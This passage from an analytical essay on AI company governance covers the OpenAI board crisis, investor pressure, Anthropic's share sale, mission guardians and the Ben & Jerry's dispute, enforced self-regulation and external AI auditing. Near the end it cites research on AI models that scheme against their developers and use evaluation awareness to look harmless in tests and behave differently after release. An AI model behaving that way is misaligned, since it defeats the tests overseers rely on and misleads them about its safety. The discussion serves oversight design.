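The directors never clearly said in public that the dispute was about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, rather than over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders.

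Toner gave a different picture in a podcast interview that May. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the loss of trust was itself a safety matter, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a release is safe. OpenAI did not publish the lawyers' full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed this.

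In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He said he had waited to act until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. The Harvard chapter's account of the directors' thinking is openly speculative, but his testimony supports its guess that the board misjudged how much power employees and Microsoft had.

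Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives one reason why the directors explained themselves so badly. Much of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati, and they felt unable to reveal this. Any internal inspector who relies on confidential sources could face the same choice between exposing those sources and having nothing to show angry colleagues.

The crisis is strong evidence that formal authority over a company can fail within days when staff, a supplier and investors oppose its use. It is weaker evidence about whether a safety committee could impose a six-week delay. The directors took the most drastic measure they had, gave almost no reasons and prepared nobody for it. A committee that asked for a short delay and published test results would threaten far less of anyone's wealth and would give employees reasons they could agree with.

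Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-regulation would prove unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments had to play an active role. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers published a reply on behalf of the new board.

The crisis also worried investors in other companies. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in May 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend answering investors and clients who wanted to know whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it could not, partly because directors elected by Anthropic's trust still owe duties to stockholders and so probably could not take such a drastic step. The duty that reassured investors therefore also limits the trust's ability to protect safety. Israel said the law on public benefit corporations gives the board "a flexibility,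 not a mandate".

### Money with conditions attached

After the crisis, investors asked in writing for changes to OpenAI's structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that the investors could claw back their money or renegotiate the valuation if, within two years, OpenAI did not become a for-profit company free of the nonprofit's control and remove the cap on their returns. The cap was at most a hundred times what they had invested. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake.

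The next round carried a larger penalty. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to raise $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Nairametrics' *OpenAI seeks $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) also lists Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive among the investors. SoftBank disclosed to its shareholders that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

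Investors got only part of what they had asked for. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on that basis in October, and investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. In February 2025, before the announcement, Musk had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Altman rejected the offer, but it may have raised the price that the nonprofit could fairly expect for its assets.

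These terms are the clearest record of investors using a funding round to change who governs an AI company. The reported conditions dealt with legal form and returns, so they are not evidence that investors interfered with safety reviews. They are also not evidence that a board held out by itself, since the nonprofit kept control after the two attorneys general had questioned the plan.

In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to an OpenAI funding round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The round reached $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia makes the chips, so both can press OpenAI as owners and as suppliers, much as Microsoft could in 2023.

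### The Anthropic share sale

Investors appear willing to back a company whose safety bodies might cost them money. When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The company had offered 825 million shares, including 23.6 million from its seven co-founders, at $70 to $78 each. It increased the number to 980 million and the price to $83.

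Those buyers got little say, because the co-founders jointly hold a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic had also told them in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks to society.

Early reports put the total at $107.3 billion, before the banks running the sale had used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) published the final figures when the sale closed on 20 November.

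| | At pricing, 18 November | Final, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to the public | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Raised from the public | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Raised in a private placement | $26.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
| Total | $107.3 billion | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the money raised from the public, before fees, and the selling stockholders received the rest. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Nearly all of them make chips or rent out computing power.

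Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, up 17%, while the main US indexes fell by more than 2%. At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

### OpenAI's fundraising during its holds

OpenAI was seeking funding in the same weeks that it was pausing some training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company wanted to raise at least $30 billion. One of their sources said investors were driving the demand for the round.

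OpenAI raised less than it wanted. By early November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it expected at most $20 billion in all, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The reported causes were a fall in AI shares, worries about infrastructure spending and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. Safety holds were not among them. The valuation was still almost 50% higher than in March.

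### Do investors accept safety holds, or expect cheap ones?

On one reading, investors have come to tolerate safety holds. They put money into OpenAI after it publicly withheld its newest model, and they bought Anthropic's shares without getting enough votes to speed up a release. They may also accept Schuett's argument that delaying a release can protect their investment.

Investors may instead tolerate holds because they expect them to cost little. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by about 70% between July and the end of September 2026, a period that included its first pauses, and customers kept paying for the models it had already released. Investors saw little sign in this period that a safety decision had cost them anything, so we can infer little from their patience about how they would react to a hold that did.

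The demand for Anthropic's shares has other explanations. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, said some buyers may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company, The Korea Times reported. Buyers also expected the shares to join the Nasdaq 100 and other indexes quickly, which would force funds that track those indexes to buy them. Some investors may have ordered more shares than they wanted because bankers had warned that many would receive less than they asked for. Orders for seven times the shares on offer are therefore weak evidence of how buyers feel about safety.

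Investors may also have cared little about votes because they trusted the founders' financial interests. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, and they sold only about $2 billion of it. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them about $15 billion, so a buyer could reasonably expect them to dislike expensive delays as much as she does. The founders' control protects Anthropic from the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's argument, but it does much less to counter the financial incentive created by their own shares, or by those of the thousands of employees whom the sale made millionaires.

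The sale price points towards the second reading. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times a year's revenue at that rate, which makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. Buyers who paid that price probably did not expect Anthropic to hold back its best model for a year, but they could have allowed for several six-week delays.

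The evidence so far supports a limited version of the amoral drift argument. Investors have tolerated holds lasting weeks at companies whose revenue was rising, but nobody has yet seen them face a hold that cost a large share of sales. When OpenAI's investors and staff believed in November 2023 that they might lose nearly everything, they reversed the board's decision in five days. The case that matters most for a safety committee falls between these two, a delay of several months while a rival takes the customers.

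Altman evidently takes the pressure seriously. He put off OpenAI's share listing so that the company could make its coming decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company", though he said he expected investors to be patient. Anthropic listed the same autumn. On its first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. The founders' votes let him keep that promise even if other shareholders object, but Anthropic will still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars while it holds back a model.

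## The case against guardians who can overrule investors

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that a safety body strong enough to overrule investors may go too far, and may damage its own cause along with the company. Their main evidence comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

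Fried and Reiter study mission guardians, whom investors do not choose and who may put a company's mission above investors' returns. The guardians they study also pick their own successors, as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees at Anthropic do. Ordinary directors often own shares, and shareholders can vote them out, but neither is true of guardians. The company also cannot pay guardians by results, because nobody can measure AI's benefit to humanity the way an accountant measures profit. A timid guardian therefore has no incentive to resist the investors, and an overconfident one can do damage before anything restrains her.

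Guardians are there to give up profit when the mission requires it, so investor losses alone would not show that such an arrangement had failed. Fried and Reiter see a clear failure when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call this outcome "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

### The board that Unilever accepted

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to fill only two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors, who at first came from the old board, elected one another and chose the chair, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

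Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged to be at odds with the brand, and it decided which charities received the company's donations. The founding documents listed eleven priorities for the social mission, including sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows.

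For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The directors sometimes considered suing, but they also won concessions. By the directors' account, when Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, the board objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The dispute over sales in Israel

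Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s in Israel and in the territories it has controlled since 1967. From about 2014, activists pressed the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the cause. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

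The two sides contradicted each other that same day. The announcement included a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement", which the chief executive had added against the board's wishes. The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel.

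Politicians from both US parties criticised the decision. At least half a dozen states, many of which have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did some Unilever shareholders, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced that he would retire.

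Unilever had meanwhile bypassed its subsidiary's directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by transferring to him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. He no longer needed a licence, so the sales the directors had tried to end could continue indefinitely.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. They sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and silencing their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. In 2025 it stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. That December, it completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum.

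Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the directors and applied it retroactively, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes.

### How much the guardians cost, and how much power they had

The size of Unilever's loss is less certain than the order of events. Fried and Reiter write that almost $10 billion of its market value disappeared within a very short period in July 2021. But Unilever published disappointing results at the same time, and the news report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when much else could have moved the shares.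 Reuters linked Jope's departure to a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK as well as to Peltz's arrival. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect from the other causes. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The directors did win promises of about $25 million for causes close to the one they had fought for. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. In 2024 the directors complained that Unilever had not kept these promises.

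Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "fully insulated" because Unilever had no right to dismiss them. But Unilever and Magnum used most of the overrides that a safety committee has to fear. Unilever bypassed the directors by giving Zinger the rights, and it cut off money to the foundation. Magnum removed directors by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the new term limits is in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the directors. They may be right, but the board's power to hurt its owner was still not enough to stop the sales.

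*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws the opposite lesson from the company's troubles. It argues that the danger comes from the parent company. As a sole shareholder with no check on its power, a parent can mistreat a subsidiary that has a social purpose and so disappoint investors who wanted both profit and activism. On that view, the law should protect such subsidiaries from their parents, whereas Fried and Reiter would prefer investors to be able to remove the guardians.

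### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk do not count

Several successful companies have long had owners who choose their own successors. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the guardians of these companies want the same thing as the shareholders.

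| Company | Guardians' purpose | Can investors dismiss the guardians? | Conflict with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Income for a school | No | Slight |
| Novo Nordisk | A stable company that funds research and charity | No | Slight |
| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission and brand integrity | Not by right | Sharp |
| OpenAI | AI that benefits humanity | No | Sharp |
| Anthropic | AI that benefits humanity, balanced with profit and other interests | Yes, by a supermajority | Sharp |

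Hershey's trustees need the company to keep paying the trust, so they would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. OpenAI's guardians, by contrast, may have to sacrifice profit. Other companies with unusual owners, such as the clothing maker Patagonia and the engineering group Bosch, have no outside investors whom a guardian could harm.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves three companies, and only two of them have guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Both of those had a public breakdown. Even if only half of all such arrangements broke down, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these did. Breakdowns also make news, while a quiet success like the Vermont factory comes to light only if someone later describes it in a lawsuit. Fried and Reiter themselves say that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely.

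### What ice cream can and cannot tell us about AI

A safety committee can base a decision to hold back a dangerous model on test results, unlike the decision about Israel. The committee in the six-week case can point to tests in which the safeguards failed a third of the time, and management can rerun them. No test could have settled whether selling ice cream in the West Bank fitted the company's values. A hold also ends when the company fixes the fault. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), supporters of guardians think advanced AI may create risks to society that ordinary corporate governance cannot manage. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and their test of failure does not consider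 that question.

The comparison is more informative about mandates. The Ben & Jerry's documents called for a "nonpartisan" mission rooted in the company's history, and Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott met neither condition. If directors could stretch a list of eleven priorities that far, OpenAI's directors could stretch "benefits all of humanity" much further. A committee that may act only on specified test results would have less discretion, but it might miss a danger that nobody had written a test for.

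The second case is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Fried and Reiter say that the directors almost wiped out the investors and may well have left the company less safe. Their reason is that Altman stayed, while Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded researchers, eventually left and founded competing companies. But Altman would also have stayed if the board had done nothing, so the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim depends on whether they caused these departures. Fried and Reiter say only that the directors may have caused or hastened them. The directors' motive is still disputed, but Fried and Reiter reply that the harm followed regardless of motive.

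*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the same five days as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted from its commitments. If so, the guardians were too weak, and making them easier to dismiss would worsen the problem.

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the risk in place. The company's charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. Under the terms set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair has described a weaker power, the right to request a delay. Fried and Reiter do not expect a second crisis soon. The present directors presumably got their seats partly because others expected them to behave differently from their predecessors, and they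 know that engineers can take an abandoned project to a rival. But directors change, and in 2000 it would have been hard to guess that the successors of Ben & Jerry's quiet board members would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

### The investors' kill switch

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust, a power they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly by deterrence, since trustees who know investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme steps. They also doubt investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, because most would not want to, and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention.

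That last claim assumes that investors can tell a real danger from a false alarm, but they may not be able to. They can see the cost of a delay in the company's sales figures, while the evidence for the delay may be in confidential tests that only the guardians and some of the staff have seen. Even investors who recognize the danger may prefer to launch if other people would bear most of the harm.

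Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, and that even a working trust can slow a company down. Since Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic's founders have secured just over half the votes, so dismissing the trustees now depends more on the founders than on outside investors.

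### Rivals who take the business

Fried and Reiter's argument about competition applies outside the ice cream business. If one company's guardians turn down a profitable but dangerous project, a company without guardians will take it up, so having guardians at only a few companies does society little good. Guardians who expect this also have less reason to intervene.

The strength of this argument depends on the company's lead and on the kind of danger. In the six-week case, a rival is due to launch a comparable model in two weeks. If the worry is that criminals will use such a model for cyberattacks, the hold delays them by two weeks, after which they can use the rival's model. With a three-month lead, the hold would delay them by the full six weeks. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the company's own conduct. If its agents are breaking into other firms' systems during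 tests, stopping the tests prevents those break-ins whatever its rivals do.

### What regulators should expect

Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most companies installing guardians voluntarily, at least without a switch that would substantially weaken them. Of the three companies, only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose the arrangement freely. OpenAI inherited it from its start as a nonprofit and kept it because two attorneys general insisted. Gioino notes that Murati and Sutskever did not adopt it at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

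Requiring guardians would not solve the problem, because guardians imposed by a regulator can also do too much. If guardians do too little, the attorneys general could step in at OpenAI, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political clout to do so effectively. Their argument therefore implies that a regulator would have to meet two demanding conditions. Guardians would have to be in place across the industry, or companies without them would take the business, and someone other than the investors would need the power to correct the guardians.

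## The case for internal inspectors backed by an outside enforcer

If someone other than the investors must be able to correct a company's safety body, the state is the obvious candidate. In his article *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite described how the state could do this without sending its own inspectors into every plant. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and with many officials.

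### Private rules, public enforcement

Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes rules for its own hazards. After hearing from citizens' groups and anyone else with an interest, a regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company pays for a compliance group that inspects its operations and recommends discipline for people who break the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough enough, and do a few spot checks of their own. A company that breaks its own rules commits an offence.

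The compliance director must also tell the regulator whenever management overrules the group, and failing to do so is a crime. If management follows the group's advice, the group's reports stay confidential. If these rules applied to the company whose safety committee wants a six-week delay, the chief executive could still release the model on Friday, but he would have to defend the decision to the regulator and perhaps in court. A company that often overruled its safety committee would attract more inspections and prosecutions.

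Braithwaite wanted inspectors inside the company because they find more violations. At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. At another company, a quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product into the tests to see who would notice. A government inspector had no legal authority to do that. But Braithwaite thought that companies that regulate themselves voluntarily mostly stop the violations that cost them money or cost nothing to fix, and that the state's job is to make them act on the rest.

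The scheme makes several overrides harder. The board could not raise the acceptable failure rate from 10% to 40% a week before launch unless the regulator first approved the new rule. Protections inside the company did the least to prevent this override. Braithwaite also suggests that a company notify the regulator, with reasons, when it dismisses a compliance director. His proposals do less to stop managers from depriving reviewers of resources. Even managers who have lost control of an inspector's budget can refuse his travel requests, give him a bad office and reshuffle his staff, and Braithwaite concedes that nobody can remove every threat of this kind.

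### Mines and drug makers

Braithwaite found no industry that used the whole scheme, but parts of it were in use in the United States. Coal mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for departing from the company's approved plan. Most approvals took the agency a couple of person-days, and unusual plans took up to thirty. At that rate, reviewing a dozen AI companies' safety frameworks would take little staff time, although the reviewers would have to understand them.

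Mines also had internal inspectors whose findings reached the government. Before each shift, a designated miner looked for hazards and wrote down violations in a book kept at the mine. Government inspectors read the book and cited the operator for anything it had not fixed. The designated miners regularly recorded serious violations, though they probably left some out.

At some American drug companies, the quality director signed a written decision on each batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. Braithwaite thought presidents would rarely do so, because losing a batch matters a great deal to the manufacturing manager but very little to the president, who would be taking a foolish personal risk by overruling the director on a drug that might injure someone. This reasoning does not carry over well to AI, because an AI company's newest model matters more to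 it than one batch does to a drug company, and the chief executive may have more to gain from releasing it than anyone below him.

Braithwaite reports seeing many drug companies whose tough compliance groups often won arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first. This is evidence that internal inspectors can prevail, at least where regulators already watch the industry closely. The evidence comes from confidential interviews, however, and he had no figures showing that these companies harmed fewer people. He called for empirical studies of the scheme's parts.

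### Penalties that rise by steps

A heavy penalty works badly as a threat if it is the only one a regulator has. The regulator will not fine a company a billion dollars because a test record arrived two days late, and the company knows it. If the regulator has only small fines, the company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

Braithwaite and Ian Ayres, a law professor and economist, dealt with this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes a revised version of the 1982 article. They arrange sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. The regulator rarely needs the sanctions at the top, but their existence makes persuasion work, because a company that refuses to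 listen knows what could follow.

An AI company might receive a formal warning and a deadline for handing over the test results after its first unreported override, a fine after the second, and an order to withdraw the model after the third. An AI regulator without the power to order a withdrawal would lack the top level of the enforcement pyramid.

### An auditor the manager can win over

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published an early model of what happens when an inspector and the person under inspection can make a deal. A principal hires an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch him. The supervisor may find evidence about the agent that the principal wants. He can hide this evidence but cannot forge it, so the agent may pay him to hide it. To get honest reports, the principal has to reward the supervisor at least as much as the agent would pay for his silence.

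*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds a second auditor to a model in which shareholders employ a manager who knows things they do not. The internal auditor costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive but never colludes. The shareholders may do best to send in the external auditor at random, which keeps the cost down and still leaves the manager and the internal auditor unsure whether their deal will hold.

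The logic fits in one line, in simplified notation that is not theirs. Let D be what the manager loses if the internal auditor reports him. Let k be the fraction of each dollar spent on winning the auditor over that is of any use to the auditor, since favours have to be discreet. An external audit follows with probability q and costs a silent internal auditor a penalty of A. If the internal auditor keeps quiet, the manager still loses D with probability q, so silence is worth (1 − q)·D to him. The auditor reports honestly if his reward w for doing so satisfies

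w ≥ k·(1 − q)·D − q·A

Suppose a product manager would lose a $4 million bonus if the internal auditor reported a problem, and half of what he spends on favours benefits that auditor. Without external audits, the reward for honesty has to be at least $2 million. If an external auditor checks one release in four, and the internal auditor loses $1 million when caught, a reward of $1.25 million is enough. If the manager's loss doubles to $8 million, the reward has to rise to $2.75 million, because he will pay more for silence. This is why Kofman and Lawarree find that shareholders should not punish managers as heavily as they can, even if the law sets no limit and audits are free.

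In their result, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. AI companies may not meet the first condition. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the settings of the test. Management can easily rebut an auditor who has weak evidence.

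The model also has shareholders who want to know the truth about the manager and therefore pay for honest audits, a feature that does not fit AI companies. In the six-week case, the shareholders gain from the override too, and nobody inside the company has a financial reason to reward the auditor for reporting it. Someone acting for the public has to set the penalties and send the external auditor.

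### When an override pays

The same reasoning gives a rule for the company as a whole. Overriding the committee pays when

G > p·F + L

G is the gain from the override, and p is the chance that an outsider finds out and punishes the company. F is the penalty. L is the internal loss that occurs whether or not an outsider finds out, for instance when safety staff resign.

In an illustrative case, the six-week delay would cost $300 million in lost sales and another $100 million from customers who sign with the rival for good, so G is $400 million. The override would cost $50 million internally, and the fine is 3% of the company's $40 billion annual turnover, or $1.2 billion. The override then pays as long as p is below about 29%, which is $400 million minus $50 million, divided by $1.2 billion.

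Without a duty to report, the regulator has to find out about overrides by itself. If p, the chance that an override is punished, is 10%, the override has an expected cost of $170 million and earns the company $400 million. If a compliance director reports four in five overrides and the regulator punishes half of those reported, p rises to 40% and the expected cost to $530 million. That is more than the override earns, so management should accept the delay.

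If the fine were capped at $1 million per breach, as it is under California's law on frontier AI, no probability of punishment would be high enough to deter the override. Even if punishment were certain, the override would cost $51 million and earn $400 million. The internal cost would have to be at least $399 million to deter it, so the committee would again depend on angry staff.

A regulator that can stop the release is a stronger deterrent because it can take away the gain as well as impose a fine. If it acts before the company has earned anything from the model, overriding the inspectors pays only when (1 − p)·G > p·F + L.

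| Fine | Can the regulator halt the release? | Overriding stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | No | 29% |
| $1.2 billion | Yes | 22% |
| $1 million | No | Never |
| $1 million | Yes | 87% |

Fines based on turnover also do little when the gain comes from the company's valuation. If a delay during a funding round would cost the owners about $3.1 billion, a $1.2 billion fine would not deter an override even if the company were sure to be caught. The power to halt the release could deter an override, but only if the regulator had a better than 71% chance of acting in time.

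Kofman and Lawarree's warning about heavy punishment applies here too. Once management has released the model, a report from the compliance director raises the chance of a fine from 10% to 40%. Her silence therefore saves the company $360 million on average, and would save it twice as much if the legislature doubled the fine. This is a reason to make the director personally liable, as Braithwaite proposes, and to check her records at random.

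The inequality assumes that the people in charge know what they are risking, which is not always true. Braithwaite's example is Allied Chemical, which earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone and released it illegally into the James River in Virginia. The company eventually paid almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary payments. Weighed against one year's profit, a 2% chance of that bill should have been enough to deter the company. But Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite believed that a compliance group with a duty to report would have told senior managers about the problem while it was still cheap to fix.

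### Outside auditors for AI companies

AI has no regulator with inspectors who could do this work, so recent proposals rely on private auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent firms and nonprofits verify what AI companies claim about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses unreleased models internally. An auditor with that access could find out whether management had ignored a committee.

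The proposal sets four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of the most capable models. For the leading few, they recommend the second as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more access and rely less on the company's word. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. A company that set out to hide an override might therefore succeed for now.

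Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

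This covers much of what Braithwaite's government inspectors would do, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to report overrides, and the auditors could not halt a release. Their full report would go to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The pressure on the company would come mostly from others who use the findings, such as government buyers and insurers. In the inequality, audits would raise the chance of discovery and the cost of lost business, but the size of any fine would still depend on legislators. Several co-authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably do some of the audits.

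Apollo Research also argues for giving outsiders access during training because a company may be unable to publish confidential evidence that a training run was safe. An outsider can examine that evidence and publish only the conclusion. Apollo accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. But finding out whether a model has learned to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers' intentions, takes different skills from building one. An outside team can specialise in this and spread the cost over several companies, provided such reviews become normal practice.

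Testing a finished model may also miss the problem. Apollo Research (2026) describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and act differently after release. To meet the condition about good information, outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals as well as its answers. An external auditor who sees only test scores is independent but may know little more than the committee learns from management's slides.

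### Can a company capture the outsider as well?

Kofman and Lawarree assume in their model that the external auditor never colludes, but real regulators sometimes grow close to the industry they supervise. Braithwaite observed that officials who confronted business tended to stay in junior posts, while those on good terms with it rose to the top. An official of the British drug industry's association told him that the association's offices had written many of the government's regulations.

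Private auditors depend on companies even more directly. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators, so a company can stop inviting one it dislikes.

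In a later paper, Kofman and Lawarree replace the incorruptible outsider with two identical auditors, either of whom might collude, and let the principal decide secretly and at random whether to use both. Hiding anything is then risky, because an auditor cannot tell whether the other will check the same work. A regulator could do this with AI companies by assigning the auditors itself and sometimes sending a second team unannounced.

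Several weak checks can also be enough together. Suppose the compliance director's reports lead to punishment in 20% of overrides, and an outside audit does so in 15%. Neither reaches the 29% threshold in the six-week case. If they work independently, the chance that at least one leads to punishment is 32%, which is above the threshold. If the same pressure silences both, for instance because the company pays both, the second check adds little.

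Ayres and Braithwaite would add public interest groups as a third party, with access to everything the regulator sees, a part in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to bring a case. Protests by local miners sometimes forced the government to withdraw its approval of a mine's roof plan. Involving outside groups would be harder for AI, because some of the evidence could help a criminal or a rival, and the people at risk do not work on the premises. A few groups with security clearance might be able to take on this role.

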